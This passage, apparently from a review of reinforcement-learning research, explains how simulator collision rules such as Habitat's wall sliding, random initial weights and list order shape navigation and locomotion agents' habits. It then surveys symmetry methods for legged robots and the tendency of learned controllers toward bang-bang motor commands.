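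An extra input can partly substitute for memory. In the 1996 video game *Pokémon Red*, the screen does not show where the player has already been. Developers who trained an agent on the game added an image that marks visited places. They reported, without giving figures, that the agent was more likely to keep revisiting the same areas and never progress without this image.

Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave all their agents an image of this kind and the three most recent screens, and tested whether adding a GRU helped. The clearest difference was in a quest that requires three interactions in a fixed order inside one house and starts over if the player leaves too soon. Agents with a GRU reached the house in 49% of episodes and completed the quest in 48%. A variant without a GRU reached the house in 71% but completed the quest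 in only 19%.

That variant also had faster text and no battle animations, so the GRU wasn't the only difference. The plain agent without a GRU completed the quest in 11% of episodes. Pleines and colleagues trained each variant only five times, and the completion rates of the GRU agents and the faster variant had standard deviations of about 40 percentage points, so chance could account for much of the gap. The fact that the GRU agents arrived less often doesn't show that memory makes exploration worse, because at least one of their five runs settled into collecting a reward for healing near the start of the game.

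### Swimmers, mice and walls

More information can lead an agent to use walls more. Chen and Yang (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning based navigation of a jellyfish-like swimmer in flows*, trained a simulated swimmer whose wake rebounds from nearby walls and pushes it off course. When they added three inputs, two for the force of the water on its body and one for the torque, the swimmer turned earlier and more smoothly, and it used the push from the wall to make rapid turns. It stayed within about two body widths of an obstacle for almost its whole journey. This is partly because a separate route planner guided it round the obstacle, but the swimmer learned to use the wall to turn.

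Wall-following is not a default of reinforcement learning. When Han and colleagues compared mice with agents, most of the mice's paths followed the walls and none of the agents' did. The agents took 7 steps on average and visited 21% of the arena, while the mice took 14 and visited 77%. In about 28% of their runs, the mice also waited near the entrance before setting off, which the agents never did.

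Missing information does not explain this difference. Both the mice and the agents could detect the robot chasing them only when it was in view, so the task was partially observable for both. The agents also knew the arena from training, and a wall gives no information about where a hidden robot is.

The agents had no strong reason to avoid being caught. Under the original reward, an agent loses 1 point if caught and gains 1 for reaching the goal, so a detour that lowers the risk of capture by one percentage point is worth only 0.02 points. With a penalty of 200, the same detour is worth about 2 points, twice the reward for reaching the goal. This is why multiplying the penalties by 200 could make the agents follow walls.

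The larger penalty did not make the agents wait at the entrance as the mice did, so Han and colleagues also changed the estimate that the agent learns from, replacing r + γQ(s′, a′) with r + γ[Q(s′, a′) − α·Var]. Var measures how much the estimated return in the next situation varies between actions, and α sets the size of the deduction. This lowers the value of situations in which a wrong move would greatly reduce the return. With both changes, the agents waited in about 32% of runs and took 13.9 steps on average, close to the mice's figures. The places they visited overlapped with the mice's by 86%, up from 21%. However, the overlap does not reflect how often an agent visits each place, and the agents still used the middle of the arena more than the mice did.

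Han and colleagues suggest that the remaining difference between the mice and the agents is inborn, since mice inherit caution from ancestors that predators hunted, while the agents had only the penalties they met in training. Agents take the shorter path through the middle once they have learned that it is safe enough, but mice keep to the walls however well they know the task. The mice also changed their behaviour after one capture, while the agents needed several.

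## How do a simulator's collision rules teach agents to slide along walls?

The blind agents followed walls because they didn't know where the open floor was. An agent with a good camera may also run along walls if hitting them has no downside. Many simulators make this possible through sliding, a rule that moves an agent along a wall when it hits one. The 2019 version of the blind agents' task used this rule.

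### One step into a wall

*Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) describes how the rule works in Habitat, the simulator in which the blind agents learned. Habitat stores a map, called a navigation mesh, of the places where the agent's body fits. When the agent steps forward, the simulator checks whether the step would end on the mesh. If the step would end off the mesh and sliding is on, the simulator moves the end point back onto the mesh, which leaves the agent farther along the wall. With sliding off, the simulator rejects the step and the agent stays roughly where it was. Turning on the spot works the same under both settings.

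Suppose an agent touches a long, straight wall and heads into it at an angle of 30 degrees. A forward step of 25 centimetres moves it 25 × cos 30°, or about 21.7 centimetres, along the wall. At 60 degrees it would move 12.5 centimetres, and only a head-on collision would stop it completely. To walk parallel to the wall instead, the agent would first have to make three 10-degree turns without moving forward. For any distance up to nearly 5 metres, sliding takes no more actions than turning first.

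Wijmans and colleagues used a reward with no term for collisions. If the wall leads towards the goal, the agent receives 0.249 for an unobstructed step, 0.216 for a slide at 30 degrees and −0.001 for a blocked step. When the simulator allows sliding, the agent therefore has little reason to learn to avoid walls.

### A rule made for players

Sliding comes from video games, where it makes characters easier for people to control. *Collision handling in virtual environments; facilitating natural user motion* compared three rules in cluttered virtual mazes. Users either passed through objects, stopped when they hit them or slid around them. People using a screen and mouse navigated best when they slid. People walk around real objects with little conscious thought, but a screen and mouse give them too little sensation and control to do the same, and sliding partly makes up for this.

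Game engines therefore have sliding built in. Godot's *CharacterBody3D*, a building block for user-controlled characters, has a function called move_and_slide(). Batra and colleagues list four research simulators besides Habitat that also had sliding on by default: MINOS, DeepMind Lab, AI2-THOR and the first version of Gibson. More recently, the navigation simulator in *Image2Sim* (2026) lets agents slide along obstacles.

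In an early report of a learner using the rule, *Deep Reinforcement Learning From Raw Pixels in Doom*, Hafner (2016) trained agents in the 1990s shooting game *Doom*. The setting is a large hall with four side rooms. Enemies appear in the hall. Two of the rooms hold stronger weapons and ammunition, and the other two hold items that restore health. The agent sees small grey images and earns 1 point for each kill. It starts each episode at a random place in the hall, facing a random direction.

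Some agents learned to walk backwards against a wall at an angle, so that they slid along it to the entrance of a side room. There they picked up a better weapon. One agent did not shoot until it had collected a rocket launcher this way. Hafner never saw an agent use the trick to reach a health room, and suggests this is because the agents lost no points for dying.

Sliding along a wall reduces how much the agent has to perceive. To walk through a doorway from a random starting point without sliding, it would have to find the doorway, aim for it and correct its course. An agent that slides can repeat the same action and let the wall guide it to the opening. Hafner describes individual episodes, but does not count how often the agents did this or compare them with agents trained without sliding. However, the behaviour could not have worked in this form if contact with the wall had stopped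 the agent.

In *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) tried to discourage wall contact through the reward instead. They trained agents in DeepMind Lab mazes, giving them 10 points for reaching the goal and 1 for each apple they found on the way. They added a wall penalty of 0.2 to keep agents from moving along the walls during early exploration. If the penalty applies at every step of contact, five steps cancel out an apple and 50 cancel out the goal.

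Dhiman and colleagues did not train agents without the penalty, so their results do not show how well it worked. A penalty also discourages all contact with walls, including contact that an agent needs to find its way, as the blind agents did. Turning sliding off stops agents from moving along a wall by pushing into it, but does not penalize them for touching it.

### The same journeys on a real robot

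In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2020), Kadian, Truong and colleagues showed how misleading sliding can be. They arranged cardboard obstacles in three layouts in a 6.5 by 10 metre laboratory room and scanned each layout into Habitat. Nine trained agents then attempted the same journeys in the scans and in the real room, where they controlled a small wheeled robot called LoCoBot. Each agent attempted five journeys per layout three times, for a total of 405 simulated runs and 405 real ones. The real runs took 40.5 hours.

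The agents had trained in scans of 72 other buildings, so the room was new to them. Each received its position, its heading and the goal's coordinates, along with a colour image, a depth image or a depth estimate computed from colour. Three had trained with sliding on, and the other six had trained with sliding off and with random errors added to their movements to imitate a real robot's imprecise motors.

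Kadian and colleagues tested whether the agents that did best in simulation also did best on the robot by calculating the correlation between nine agents' simulated and real scores, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship. With sliding on in the simulated tests, the correlation for success rate was 0.18. Nearly all the agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. The correlation for SPL, which also takes path length into account, was 0.603. Of the 36 pairs of agents, nine changed order between simulation and reality.

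When the researchers turned sliding off in the simulated tests, the correlation rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL, and only five pairs of agents changed order. Of the 22 combinations of sliding and motor noise they tried, no sliding and no noise matched the robot best. The original setting had no noise either, so the improvement came from the sliding rule alone. These figures probably overstate the match somewhat, because Kadian and colleagues chose the best setting using the same nine agents and room that they used to report the results.

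The researchers traced much of the original mismatch to agents that cut corners by sliding. When an agent touching an obstacle tried to step forward into it, the simulator moved the agent round the side. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from start to end. When the agent slid round a corner, that line could pass through the obstacle, so some paths scored as shorter than the shortest possible route. On the robot, bump sensors force a stop on contact, and commands to move forward into an obstacle have no effect. The researchers ended any run with more than 40 collisions, partly to protect the robot and partly because a robot that collided that often was usually stuck.

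Kadian and colleagues write that policies of this kind fail disastrously in the real world, but their results are more mixed. In scans of other buildings, the three agents trained with sliding had an average SPL of 61% when they could slide and 34% when they could not. The average for the six trained without it fell less, from 63% to 46%. On the real robot, however, the agents trained with sliding averaged 61% and the others 55%. The difference in motor noise during training makes this a poor test of sliding, and a room with a few large boxes is more forgiving than a furnished home. Still, training with sliding evidently did not make the agents useless on a robot.

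The study changed common practice. The organisers of the 2020 Habitat navigation challenge turned sliding off, as did Truong, Chernova and Batra (2021) in *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents*, to keep their agents from exploiting it. However, sliding remained on by default in Habitat.

### Finding the place in a photograph

The default setting later distorted a debate about computer vision. In image goal navigation, the agent receives a photograph taken at the goal instead of the goal's coordinates, and it has to compare the photograph with its current view to work out which way to go. Researchers disagreed about whether an agent could learn to make this comparison from the navigation reward alone or needed separate training for its vision network first.

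DEBiT, a system with a large pre-trained vision network, reached the goal in 94% of episodes. FGPrompt, a much smaller network, reached it in 92% without pre-training, which suggested that training on the reward alone was enough. In *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025), Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf examined the published code and found that FGPrompt used Habitat's default setting, which allows sliding. DEBiT and four other projects they checked had turned sliding off.

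They therefore trained the competing designs under identical conditions, once with sliding and once without. Each agent has a GRU for memory and trains for 500 million steps. It must stop within 1 metre of the place in the photograph, in at most 1,000 steps. The reward is 10 for success, plus 1 per metre of progress, minus 0.01 per step. The designs differ mainly in the encoder, the part of the network that turns the two images into features for the policy.

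In late fusion, a separate network reduces each image to a short list of numbers, and the agent compares only the two lists. By then, much of the detail about where a particular door frame or table leg appears in each image may be gone.

Channel stacking combines the images before the network processes them. A colour image has three channels, for red, green and blue, so two images make a stack of six. A single network processes the whole stack and can compare small parts of the images from its first layer onwards. Some versions add a SpaceToDepth step, which cuts the image into small blocks and turns the pixels of each block into extra channels. The image becomes a quarter as wide and a quarter as high, with 16 times as many channels, so each of the network's filters covers more of the scene.

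DEBiT compares the current view with the goal image using cross-attention, which divides both images into patches and calculates how strongly each patch in one relates to every patch in the other. This suits the task because the same table leg may appear on the left of one image and the right of the other. The encoder first learns from pairs of images to estimate how far the camera moved and turned between them, and how much of the goal image is visible in the current view. Its weights then stay fixed while the rest of the agent learns to navigate.

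Monaci and colleagues tested each agent under the same collision rule it had trained with. The percentages of successful episodes were as follows:

| Encoder | With sliding | Without sliding |
|---|---:|---:|
| Late fusion | 13.8 | 12.8 |
| Late fusion with SpaceToDepth | 12.5 | 13.2 |
| Channel stacking | 83.2 | 44.6 |
| Channel stacking with SpaceToDepth | 83.6 | 31.7 |
| Cross-attention, no pre-training | 0.0 | 0.0 |
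| Cross-attention, pre-trained | 90.5 | 81.7 |

The small stacked network with SpaceToDepth came within 7 points of the large pre-trained one with sliding on, but trailed it by 50 points with sliding off. The apparent success of learning from reward alone therefore depended largely on the collision rule. The late-fusion agents' scores hardly changed, but they were so low under either rule that they had little room to fall. Monaci and colleagues give a single figure for each agent, without the spread across repeated training runs, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the 52-point drop for stacking with SpaceToDepth, particularly as the other stacked designs also lost more than 35 points.

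### Learning under one rule and moving to the other

Navigation is harder without sliding, because an agent that hits a wall has to turn before it can go on. This could explain the whole drop, if agents learned the same skills under both rules and just had more trouble using them without sliding. To find out, Monaci and colleagues turned sliding off and tested the agent that used channel stacking with SpaceToDepth and had trained with sliding on.

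When tested without sliding, the agent trained with sliding succeeded in 54.6% of episodes, compared with 31.7% for the agent trained without it all along. After another 100 million steps of training without sliding, the transferred agent reached 65.7%. The extra steps can't explain its lead, because it was already ahead before them.

The two agents also failed in different ways over 994 test episodes without sliding. The agent that had always trained without sliding usually failed by stopping too early, more than a metre from the goal. The agent that had trained with sliding mostly failed by getting stuck and running out of time, usually far from the goal. Monaci and colleagues think it was probably still trying to slide along obstacles. Kadian and colleagues had warned about this habit, but here the more capable agent had it. Further training without sliding removed much of it.

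Monaci and colleagues then transferred only parts of the agent. When they kept the encoder from the agent trained with sliding and trained a new memory and policy without sliding, the success rate was 38.5%, still above 31.7%. When they kept the memory and policy and trained a new encoder, the success rate was at most 6.1%. Some of what the agent had gained from sliding was therefore in its visual encoder, although transferring the whole agent worked much better.

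The pre-trained cross-attention agent showed the opposite pattern. After training with sliding, it succeeded in 59.5% of episodes without it, and further training raised this to 79.6%. An agent trained without sliding from the start reached 81.7%. With a good encoder, the agent gained no advantage from learning with sliding and had to unlearn the habit.

### How a motion rule might affect vision

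A simulator's collision rule affects how well a network compares photographs. Monaci and colleagues conjecture that sliding helps because it gives the agent more practice at matching its view to the photograph. An agent that trains without sliding keeps getting stuck, so it seldom reaches the last few metres of an episode, where the two look most alike. With sliding, even a clumsy agent reaches the goal often enough to learn what a match looks like.

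They confirmed that agents training without sliding repeatedly get stuck. They also tested the encoders separately from navigation. They froze each encoder and trained a small network to estimate from its output where the goal photograph was taken relative to the current view. For channel stacking with SpaceToDepth, the estimate was correct to within 2 metres and 20 degrees for 41.6% of image pairs when the encoder had trained with sliding, and for 31.9% when it had trained without. No agent moves or collides in this test, so the difference must come from what the encoders had learned.

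However, poorer vision probably doesn't explain the whole drop in success. For channel stacking without SpaceToDepth, the same measure fell only from 29.3% to 26.9%, while the success rate fell by almost half. Part of the drop must come from the greater difficulty of moving around, or from what the policy learned about it. Training agents without sliding, but starting many of their episodes a few metres from the goal, would test the conjecture more directly. If lack of practice near the goal holds the encoder back, these agents should learn to compare images about as well as those that can slide.

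The robot results of Kadian and colleagues fit the conjecture but are weak evidence for it. Their colour-camera agent trained with sliding had an SPL of 61% on the robot, against 33% and 44% for the two trained without it. The depth-camera agents, which receive distances directly and have less to learn about vision, showed no such advantage, with an SPL of 64% for the agent trained with sliding and 59% and 74% for the two trained without it. The added motor noise could also have held back the colour-camera agents trained without sliding.

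### Contact in recent agents

Pham and colleagues tested six published agents that follow written directions, such as "go downstairs and stop by the kitchen table," through scanned buildings. Not all of these agents learned by reinforcement, but they all move in Habitat, where tests of this kind commonly leave sliding enabled. Pham and colleagues found this setting reported in only three of the papers they surveyed.

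With sliding on, between 38.5% and 56.8% of each agent's successful episodes included at least one collision, and the agent with the highest success rate also had the highest share of successes with collisions. Turning sliding off lowered success rates by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points, and the best agent had the largest drop, from 67.5% to 31.4%. The share of episodes in which an agent made at least five forward moves in a row without getting anywhere rose from about 5% to between 43% and 71%.

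The agents' weights stayed the same throughout, so their route-finding ability could not have changed. Many of them lacked a way to recover from a collision. Pham and colleagues added a small program that records where a forward step has failed and makes the agent turn away instead of trying again. With sliding turned off, this program alone raised one agent's success rate from 50.5% to 57.6%, closing about half of the gap to the 64.6% it achieved with sliding. A fuller version, which also uses depth images to prevent some collisions, recovered between 49% and 81% of the lost success in the five agents they tried it on.

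They also ran the fuller version in four of the agents with sliding enabled. It removed 58% to 88% of the steps that involved a collision and changed success rates by no more than a percentage point, so most of the contact had neither helped nor hindered these agents in reaching their goals.

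## Why do agents favour one side, one leg or one item in a list?

In the room with one door, circling clockwise or anticlockwise is equally good. Other tasks also offer options of equal or nearly equal value. A robot may stand halfway between two targets, or have two identical legs, either of which could lead. Trained agents often take the same option every time, and the reward alone cannot explain which one.

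### Before any training

An agent's network starts training with random weights. *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies* (Adamczyk, 2025) showed that an untrained agent tends to move in a nearly straight line rather than jitter about its starting point.

The network's weights are random, but they stay the same from one step to the next. Its output usually changes gradually with its input, so nearby positions lead to similar actions. Each step moves the agent only a short way, so its second action resembles its first and it keeps going in roughly the same direction.

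Adamczyk gives an exact formula for this similarity in networks with a single, extremely wide hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones. If the network has no constant terms, the correlation between its actions in two positions, taken over all random weights, is [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π, where θ is the angle between the two positions as seen from the origin. The correlation is 1 for positions in the same direction, 0.88 for positions 30 degrees apart, 0.32 at 90 degrees and 0 for opposite directions.

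Adamczyk also proves a limit on how far the path can bend. If the first action moves the agent by c, then after t steps the agent is within ½δk₁k₂t² of the point it would have reached by repeating that movement. Here δ is the longest possible step, k₁ is the most the movement can change per unit change in action, and k₂ is the most the action can change per unit change in position. With c = δ = 0.1, k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 0.1, after 5 steps the agent is within 0.125 of the end of a straight path 0.5 long. After 20 steps the limit is 2, as long as the path itself, so it no longer guarantees that the agent has left its starting point.

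Before training, each random network already favours one direction, so an agent that returns to the same starting point will set off the same way again. Nobody designed this preference, and averaged over many networks, no direction is more likely than another.

When Adamczyk drew new random weights at every step, this consistency disappeared and the agent moved in a random walk. In a toy test with a narrow hallway through a barrier, agents with fixed weights often walked straight past the hallway. Agents with constantly changing weights got through eventually, but slowly. A hybrid that kept its weights fixed for the first few steps and then began redrawing them explored more effectively than either.

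These results show that an agent's first experiences can be lopsided. They do not show that trained agents inherit their habits from their starting weights, because the agents tested had no training or reward and moved in a very simple world. Early behaviour does sometimes persist, as it did in the water-maze agents that learned to circle early and kept doing it. However, many learning methods add random noise to the agent's actions, which weakens the initial preference. Whether that preference survives depends on how strongly the reward discourages it.

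### The second target on the list

One such preference appears to have remained after 10 million steps of training. In *From Vision to Decision*, Wang, Sebastián and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to reach any one of two or three targets in an empty square arena, as a comparison for a controller they had designed by hand. The robot's neural network receives the robot's position and velocity, followed by a list with three slots for the targets' relative positions. The reward is 1 when the robot is very close to a target, and otherwise minus the distance to the nearest one. The order of the list does not affect the reward.

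The best policy is to go to the nearest target. Wang and colleagues tested the network at many points during training, each time from 200 random starting arrangements, and recorded which slot held the target the robot chose. The robot headed for the target in the second slot instead of the nearest one, and training never corrected this.

Wang and colleagues write that the favoured slot seems to depend only on the network's random starting weights. This is plausible because an ordinary network has separate weights for each slot, which start out different. However, Wang and colleagues do not report how many networks favoured each slot, so readers cannot rule out a systematic bias. The slots may not be quite equal, since half of the training episodes have only two targets and leave one slot empty.

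The reward probably failed to correct the habit because the robot could cross the whole arena in about a dozen steps, so going to the wrong target delayed it very little. Heading for a fixed slot is also a simpler rule than comparing three distances. When Wang and colleagues limited the robot's speed to 0.3 metres per second, which makes detours take longer, the preference partly disappeared after 2 million steps. They do not consider this a general solution, because it changes the robot instead of the way it learns.

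Shuffling the list at every step worked much better. A robot that always heads for the target in the second slot then has to keep changing course, because that slot may hold a different target at the next step. The robot still did not always choose the nearest target. Shuffling pushes the network to treat the slots alike but does not guarantee that it will treat them exactly alike.

The preference was clearest when the targets were equally far away. The robot then went to the same one every time, even with random errors in its position. Always choosing the same target at an exact tie does not reduce the reward, so a better reward for reaching the nearest target would not remove the habit. A designer who looked only at how often the robot reached a target would not notice it. Wang and colleagues say they thought of shuffling only because they had examined how the policy chose.

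A network that ignores order by design avoids favouring items for their position in a list. *Ranked by Position* (2026) measured this in a different kind of system, language models that rank films. Moving a film through the input list changed its average rank by up to 3.09 places in an ordinary model, but by only 0.06 in one built to be insensitive to order.

Rewarding random behaviour is a less reliable remedy. Many learning methods include a bonus for unpredictable actions, which should discourage an agent from always choosing the same one of two equal options. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) analyses such bonuses in games where agents cooperate with incomplete information. A large enough bonus can stop the agents from favouring one of several equivalent actions, though it may also make them act almost at random. In one game the bonus has the opposite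 effect, because the agents get the largest total bonus by mostly choosing the same action in the first round.

### One foot in front

The same problem occurs with legs as with slots in a list. Su, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Symmetry in RL-based Legged Locomotion Control*, trained four-legged robots to stand on their hind legs and turn, using a reward that treats left and right alike. In each of three training runs, the ordinary policy kept one foot ahead of the other for balance, the right foot in two runs and the left in one. This is consistent with the leading foot being decided by chance, but three runs are too few to rule out a bias.

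In *PhoneBot* (2026), Hou, Wang and colleagues report a similar gait in a 48-centimetre humanoid that uses a smartphone as its computer. The robot kept its left foot in front while its right leg carried most of the load. They describe this gait as a local optimum, meaning that small changes to it lower the return, although a very different gait would earn more. The robot's body is symmetric, so its mechanics don't require a limp. The humanoid footballer in *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025) also kicked mostly with one foot, until its developers added a term to its training that encouraged symmetry. It then chose its foot according to where the ball was.

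Simulators can make such gaits look better than they are. Mishra, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) point out in *Augmenting learning using symmetry in a biologically-inspired domain* that a real walker wears out a leg by dragging it. Simulated walkers don't have this problem. The staggered gait that Su and colleagues found earned high returns in simulation but failed on the real robot. They attribute this to the simulator's imprecise model of contact with the ground.

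### What mirror symmetry requires

A policy is mirror-symmetric if reflecting the situation also reflects the action. In symbols, π(M(s)) = M(π(s)), where s is the situation, π is the policy and M swaps left and right.

Suppose a robot has one hip joint on each side. Its policy receives the two joint angles, left first, and outputs a change for each. When the angles are (20°, −10°), the left leg is in front and the right leg behind, and the policy outputs (−20°, 25°), which pulls the left leg back and swings the right one forward. In the mirrored situation, the angles are (−10°, 20°), and a symmetric policy must output (25°, −20°). If the policy outputs (10°, −20°) instead, the left leg swings less far forward than the right leg did, and the robot limps.

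For a full robot, M also reverses the sign of sideways quantities, so a command to walk left becomes a command to walk right. A command to walk forward stays the same.

The rule allows the two legs to do different things at the same time, as in the example, where the symmetric policy moves them in opposite directions. Mishra and colleagues note that the definition covers both a human walk, in which the legs alternate, and gaits in which the left and right sides move together.

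### Three ways to prevent a limp

In *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion*, Yu, Turk and Liu (2018) penalised asymmetry during training. For each situation s, the learner also computes the action the policy π would take in the mirrored situation M(s), then reflects that action back. The penalty is the squared difference between the reflected action and the policy's action in s, ‖π(s) − M(π(M(s)))‖². In the two-joint example, the limping output (10°, −20°) reflects back to (−20°, 10°), which differs from (−20°, 25°) by 15° in one joint, so the penalty is 225.

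This penalty is a term in the loss that training minimises, separate from the reward. It depends directly on the network's weights, so the learner can calculate how to change them without waiting to see how the robot moves. Measuring the symmetry of the movement would take at least one full stride, which the agent may not manage early in training.

Yu and colleagues measured asymmetry with an index that is 0 when the average torque in the two legs is equal. The penalty lowered the index from 0.4982 to 0.0026 for a simulated pair of running legs, and from 0.0391 to 0.0144 for a complete running humanoid. The random seed still determined whether a simulated four-legged animal that had to move at 7 metres per second learned to trot or to gallop.

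A mirror penalty can also cause a new habit. *Echo in the Steps* (2026), a study of humanoids crossing obstacles, found that the penalty alone could hinder early exploration and lead to hopping with both legs together, which satisfies the mirror rule. To correct this, the study added a second penalty for moving both legs in the same direction while the robot is travelling.

The second approach is to add a mirrored copy of every recorded experience to the training data, with left and right exchanged and the reward unchanged. Mishra and colleagues did this for a simulated four-legged walker and slowed its data collection to resemble a real robot's. Across ten training runs per condition, the agents with mirrored data generally learned faster. Hou and colleagues found that mirrored data gave their humanoid a balanced walk, spread the load more evenly over its joints and made training more consistent.

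Mirroring data takes a lot of computation when the policy has a camera and a memory, because the network must process each reflected image and compute what its memory would have contained. *SSR* (2026) avoids this for a humanoid by processing only the original image and reflecting the resulting features. This works only if the encoder is symmetric, so that reflecting its output has the same effect as reflecting its input.

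The third approach makes an asymmetric policy impossible by sharing weights between the two sides. In the two-joint robot, an ordinary single-layer network has four weights, one from each input to each output. A symmetric network has only two. One weight, a, connects each leg's angle to the same leg's output, and the other, b, connects it to the opposite leg's output:

left output = a × left angle + b × right angle

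right output = a × right angle + b × left angle

With a = −0.5 and b = 1, the situation (20°, −10°) gives the outputs (−20°, 25°), and the mirrored situation (−10°, 20°) gives (25°, −20°). Training can change a and b, but mirrored situations will always give mirrored outputs.

*Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle to larger networks for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 27 controlled joints. The robot must follow random commands to walk and turn. Its learner has an actor network, which chooses actions, and a critic network, which estimates the return and is needed only in training. A symmetric critic gives a situation and its mirror image the same estimate.

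Nie and colleagues compared four versions in simulation. The table gives the average velocity error, with its spread, and two measures of asymmetry. The first compares the policy's actions in mirrored situations, and the second compares each joint's action with the opposite joint's action half a stride later.

| Version | Velocity error (cm/s) | Mirror mismatch (rad) | Half-stride mismatch (rad) |
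|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary networks | 16.43 ± 9.54 | 0.308 | 0.225 |
| Mirror penalty | 13.91 ± 8.53 | 0.082 | 0.166 |
| Symmetric actor only | 11.06 ± 8.63 | 0 | 0.092 |
| Symmetric actor and critic | 9.85 ± 1.54 | 0 | 0.079 |

The ordinary policy took steps of 0.13 metres with one foot and 0.25 metres with the other. The mirror penalty made the steps more even, but the robot still tended to veer left and lift one foot differently from the other. Since the penalty only discourages asymmetry, some asymmetry can remain if removing it would make the policy worse in other ways.

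Most of the reduction in velocity error came from the symmetric actor. Adding the symmetric critic lowered the average error by a further 1.21 cm/s, which is small compared with the spread, but it made the error far more consistent. An ordinary critic may give different estimates for a situation and its mirror image, and so push a symmetric actor in conflicting directions.

Built-in symmetry also lets an agent handle situations it has never seen. Su and colleagues trained robots to push open right-hinged doors, then tested them on both right- and left-hinged doors. The ordinary policy succeeded 43% of the time and almost never opened a left-hinged door. The symmetric policy succeeded 66% of the time, about equally often on each side. Its success rate varied widely between the three training runs (standard deviation 23 percentage points), so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

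### Robots that are not symmetric

The main objection to these methods is that real robots and tasks are not perfectly symmetric. *Addressing imperfect symmetry* (Abreu, Reis and Lau, 2023) compares robots to people, who mostly have a dominant hand and learn to compensate for small differences between their limbs. If a robot's left motor is weaker than its right, an uneven gait may work best, and forcing the policy to be symmetric would then make the robot walk worse.

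A symmetric policy can also get stuck in a symmetric pose. If both legs of the two-joint robot are at 0°, the situation is its own mirror image, so the policy must give both legs the same output. The robot can jump or stand still, but it cannot put one foot forward unless an outside disturbance breaks the symmetry.

Su and colleagues solved this by adding a clock signal that tracks the phase of the stride. Reflection also changes the clock signal, so a robot standing straight no longer receives the same input as its mirror image. The clock then determines which leg goes first. Abreu and colleagues instead stopped enforcing symmetry in and around such poses.

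The mirror rule can still be used for asymmetric tasks, because it permits uneven movement in an uneven situation. Yu and colleagues trained a humanoid to walk with a 10-kilogram object in its right hand, and it moved more vigorously on its left side to compensate, despite the mirror penalty. The rule requires only that the humanoid would do the reverse with the object in its left hand.

A symmetric policy can still compensate poorly for a load. It could drift left with the load in one hand and right by the same amount with the load in the other. To address this, *ReACT* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives a humanoid an estimate of the force from the load, which reverses along with everything else under reflection. It also trains the robot on matched trials with no load, 4 kilograms on the left and 4 kilograms on the right, and penalises differences in how it moves between them. With loads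 in one hand, the real robot reached its goal without a collision in all 40 navigation trials.

Hidden differences between the two sides are harder to handle, because the policy's inputs don't show them. When Su and colleagues had a real robot turn while standing on its hind legs, the policy trained with mirrored data was sturdier than the one with built-in symmetry, and completed 9 out of 10 trials. They suggest that mirrored data lets the policy adapt to slight asymmetries, such as uneven weight or differences between motors. In the door task, where the main symmetry is in the task rather than the robot's body, the policy with built-in symmetry also did better on the real robot.

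Some methods are designed to learn where the symmetry fails. Abreu and colleagues let the program adjust which action it treats as the mirrored one during training, so that a weak left leg might get a stronger command than a healthy right one. On a simulated four-legged robot with various imperfections, this method matched or beat the alternatives in most tests. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025) describes a learner that uses a symmetric network but switches to an ordinary one where the symmetry fails. The extra networks that detect these situations lengthen training, and the method has little advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning if the symmetry fails almost everywhere.

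## Why do learned controllers push their motors to the limit?

A policy that controls motors can usually choose any force within a range, but many trained policies mostly choose the largest or smallest force available. Engineers call this bang-bang control. In *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (2026), He, Zhou and colleagues trained a simulated pair of human legs with 80 muscles to walk. About 89% of the muscle commands were within 5% of the top or bottom of the range, compared with the 10% expected if commands were spread evenly.

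Sometimes full force is the best choice for the task. In other cases, the habit comes from how the policy turns its network's output into an action.

### When full force is best

Suppose a motor command u can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, each unit of u adds 0.8 to the future return, and effort carries a penalty of cu². The best command is the one that maximises 0.8u − cu². With no penalty (c = 0), this is a rising straight line, so the best command is at the top of the range, u = 1. With a penalty, the curve peaks where its slope, 0.8 − 2cu, is zero. This is at u = 0.4/c, which gives 0.8 when c is 0.5 and 0.4 when c is 1. If c is below 0.4, the peak lies outside the range and full force is still best, so a small effort penalty may not change the habit.

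The shape of the penalty also matters. With a penalty of c|u|, the best command u is 1 if c is below 0.8 and 0 if c is above it. The motor is therefore either at full force or off, a pattern called "bang-off-bang" control.

*Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski et al., 2021) derives the same results for any system whose motion follows ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)a, where s is the state and a is the action. The functions f and g can be arbitrarily complicated, but the action must enter linearly, as a motor's torque does. The part of the objective that depends on the current action is then p·g(s)a − c(a), where p is the value of a small change in the state and c(a) is the penalty on effort. If effort is not penalized, the best action is 1 when p·g(s) is positive and −1 when it is negative. The derivation assumes continuous time, which the short time steps of most simulators approximate.

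The fastest way to bring a cart to rest at a target, for example, is to push at full force one way and then the other. Shamass (2026), in *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC*, trained agents on this task with SAC (soft actor-critic), a standard learning algorithm. The agents scored −31.6 on average, close to the optimum of −30.3, although only 32% of their commands were at 90% of full force or more. Shamass then changed the algorithm to drive commands harder towards the limits. This raised the share to 99%, but the agents reached the target in only 2% of attempts. The difficult part of the task is knowing when to switch direction, and an agent that always uses full force can still switch at the wrong time.

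### A choice between two extremes

Seyde and colleagues tested whether agents need any commands between the maximum and minimum, using eight simulated tasks that included balancing a pole on a cart and making a walker, a dog and a humanoid walk. In a standard policy, the network outputs the mean of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution for each joint, and the agent draws its command from it. The researchers replaced the Gaussian with a weighted coin toss between the maximum and minimum command. They tried this with four learning algorithms, one of which learned from images.

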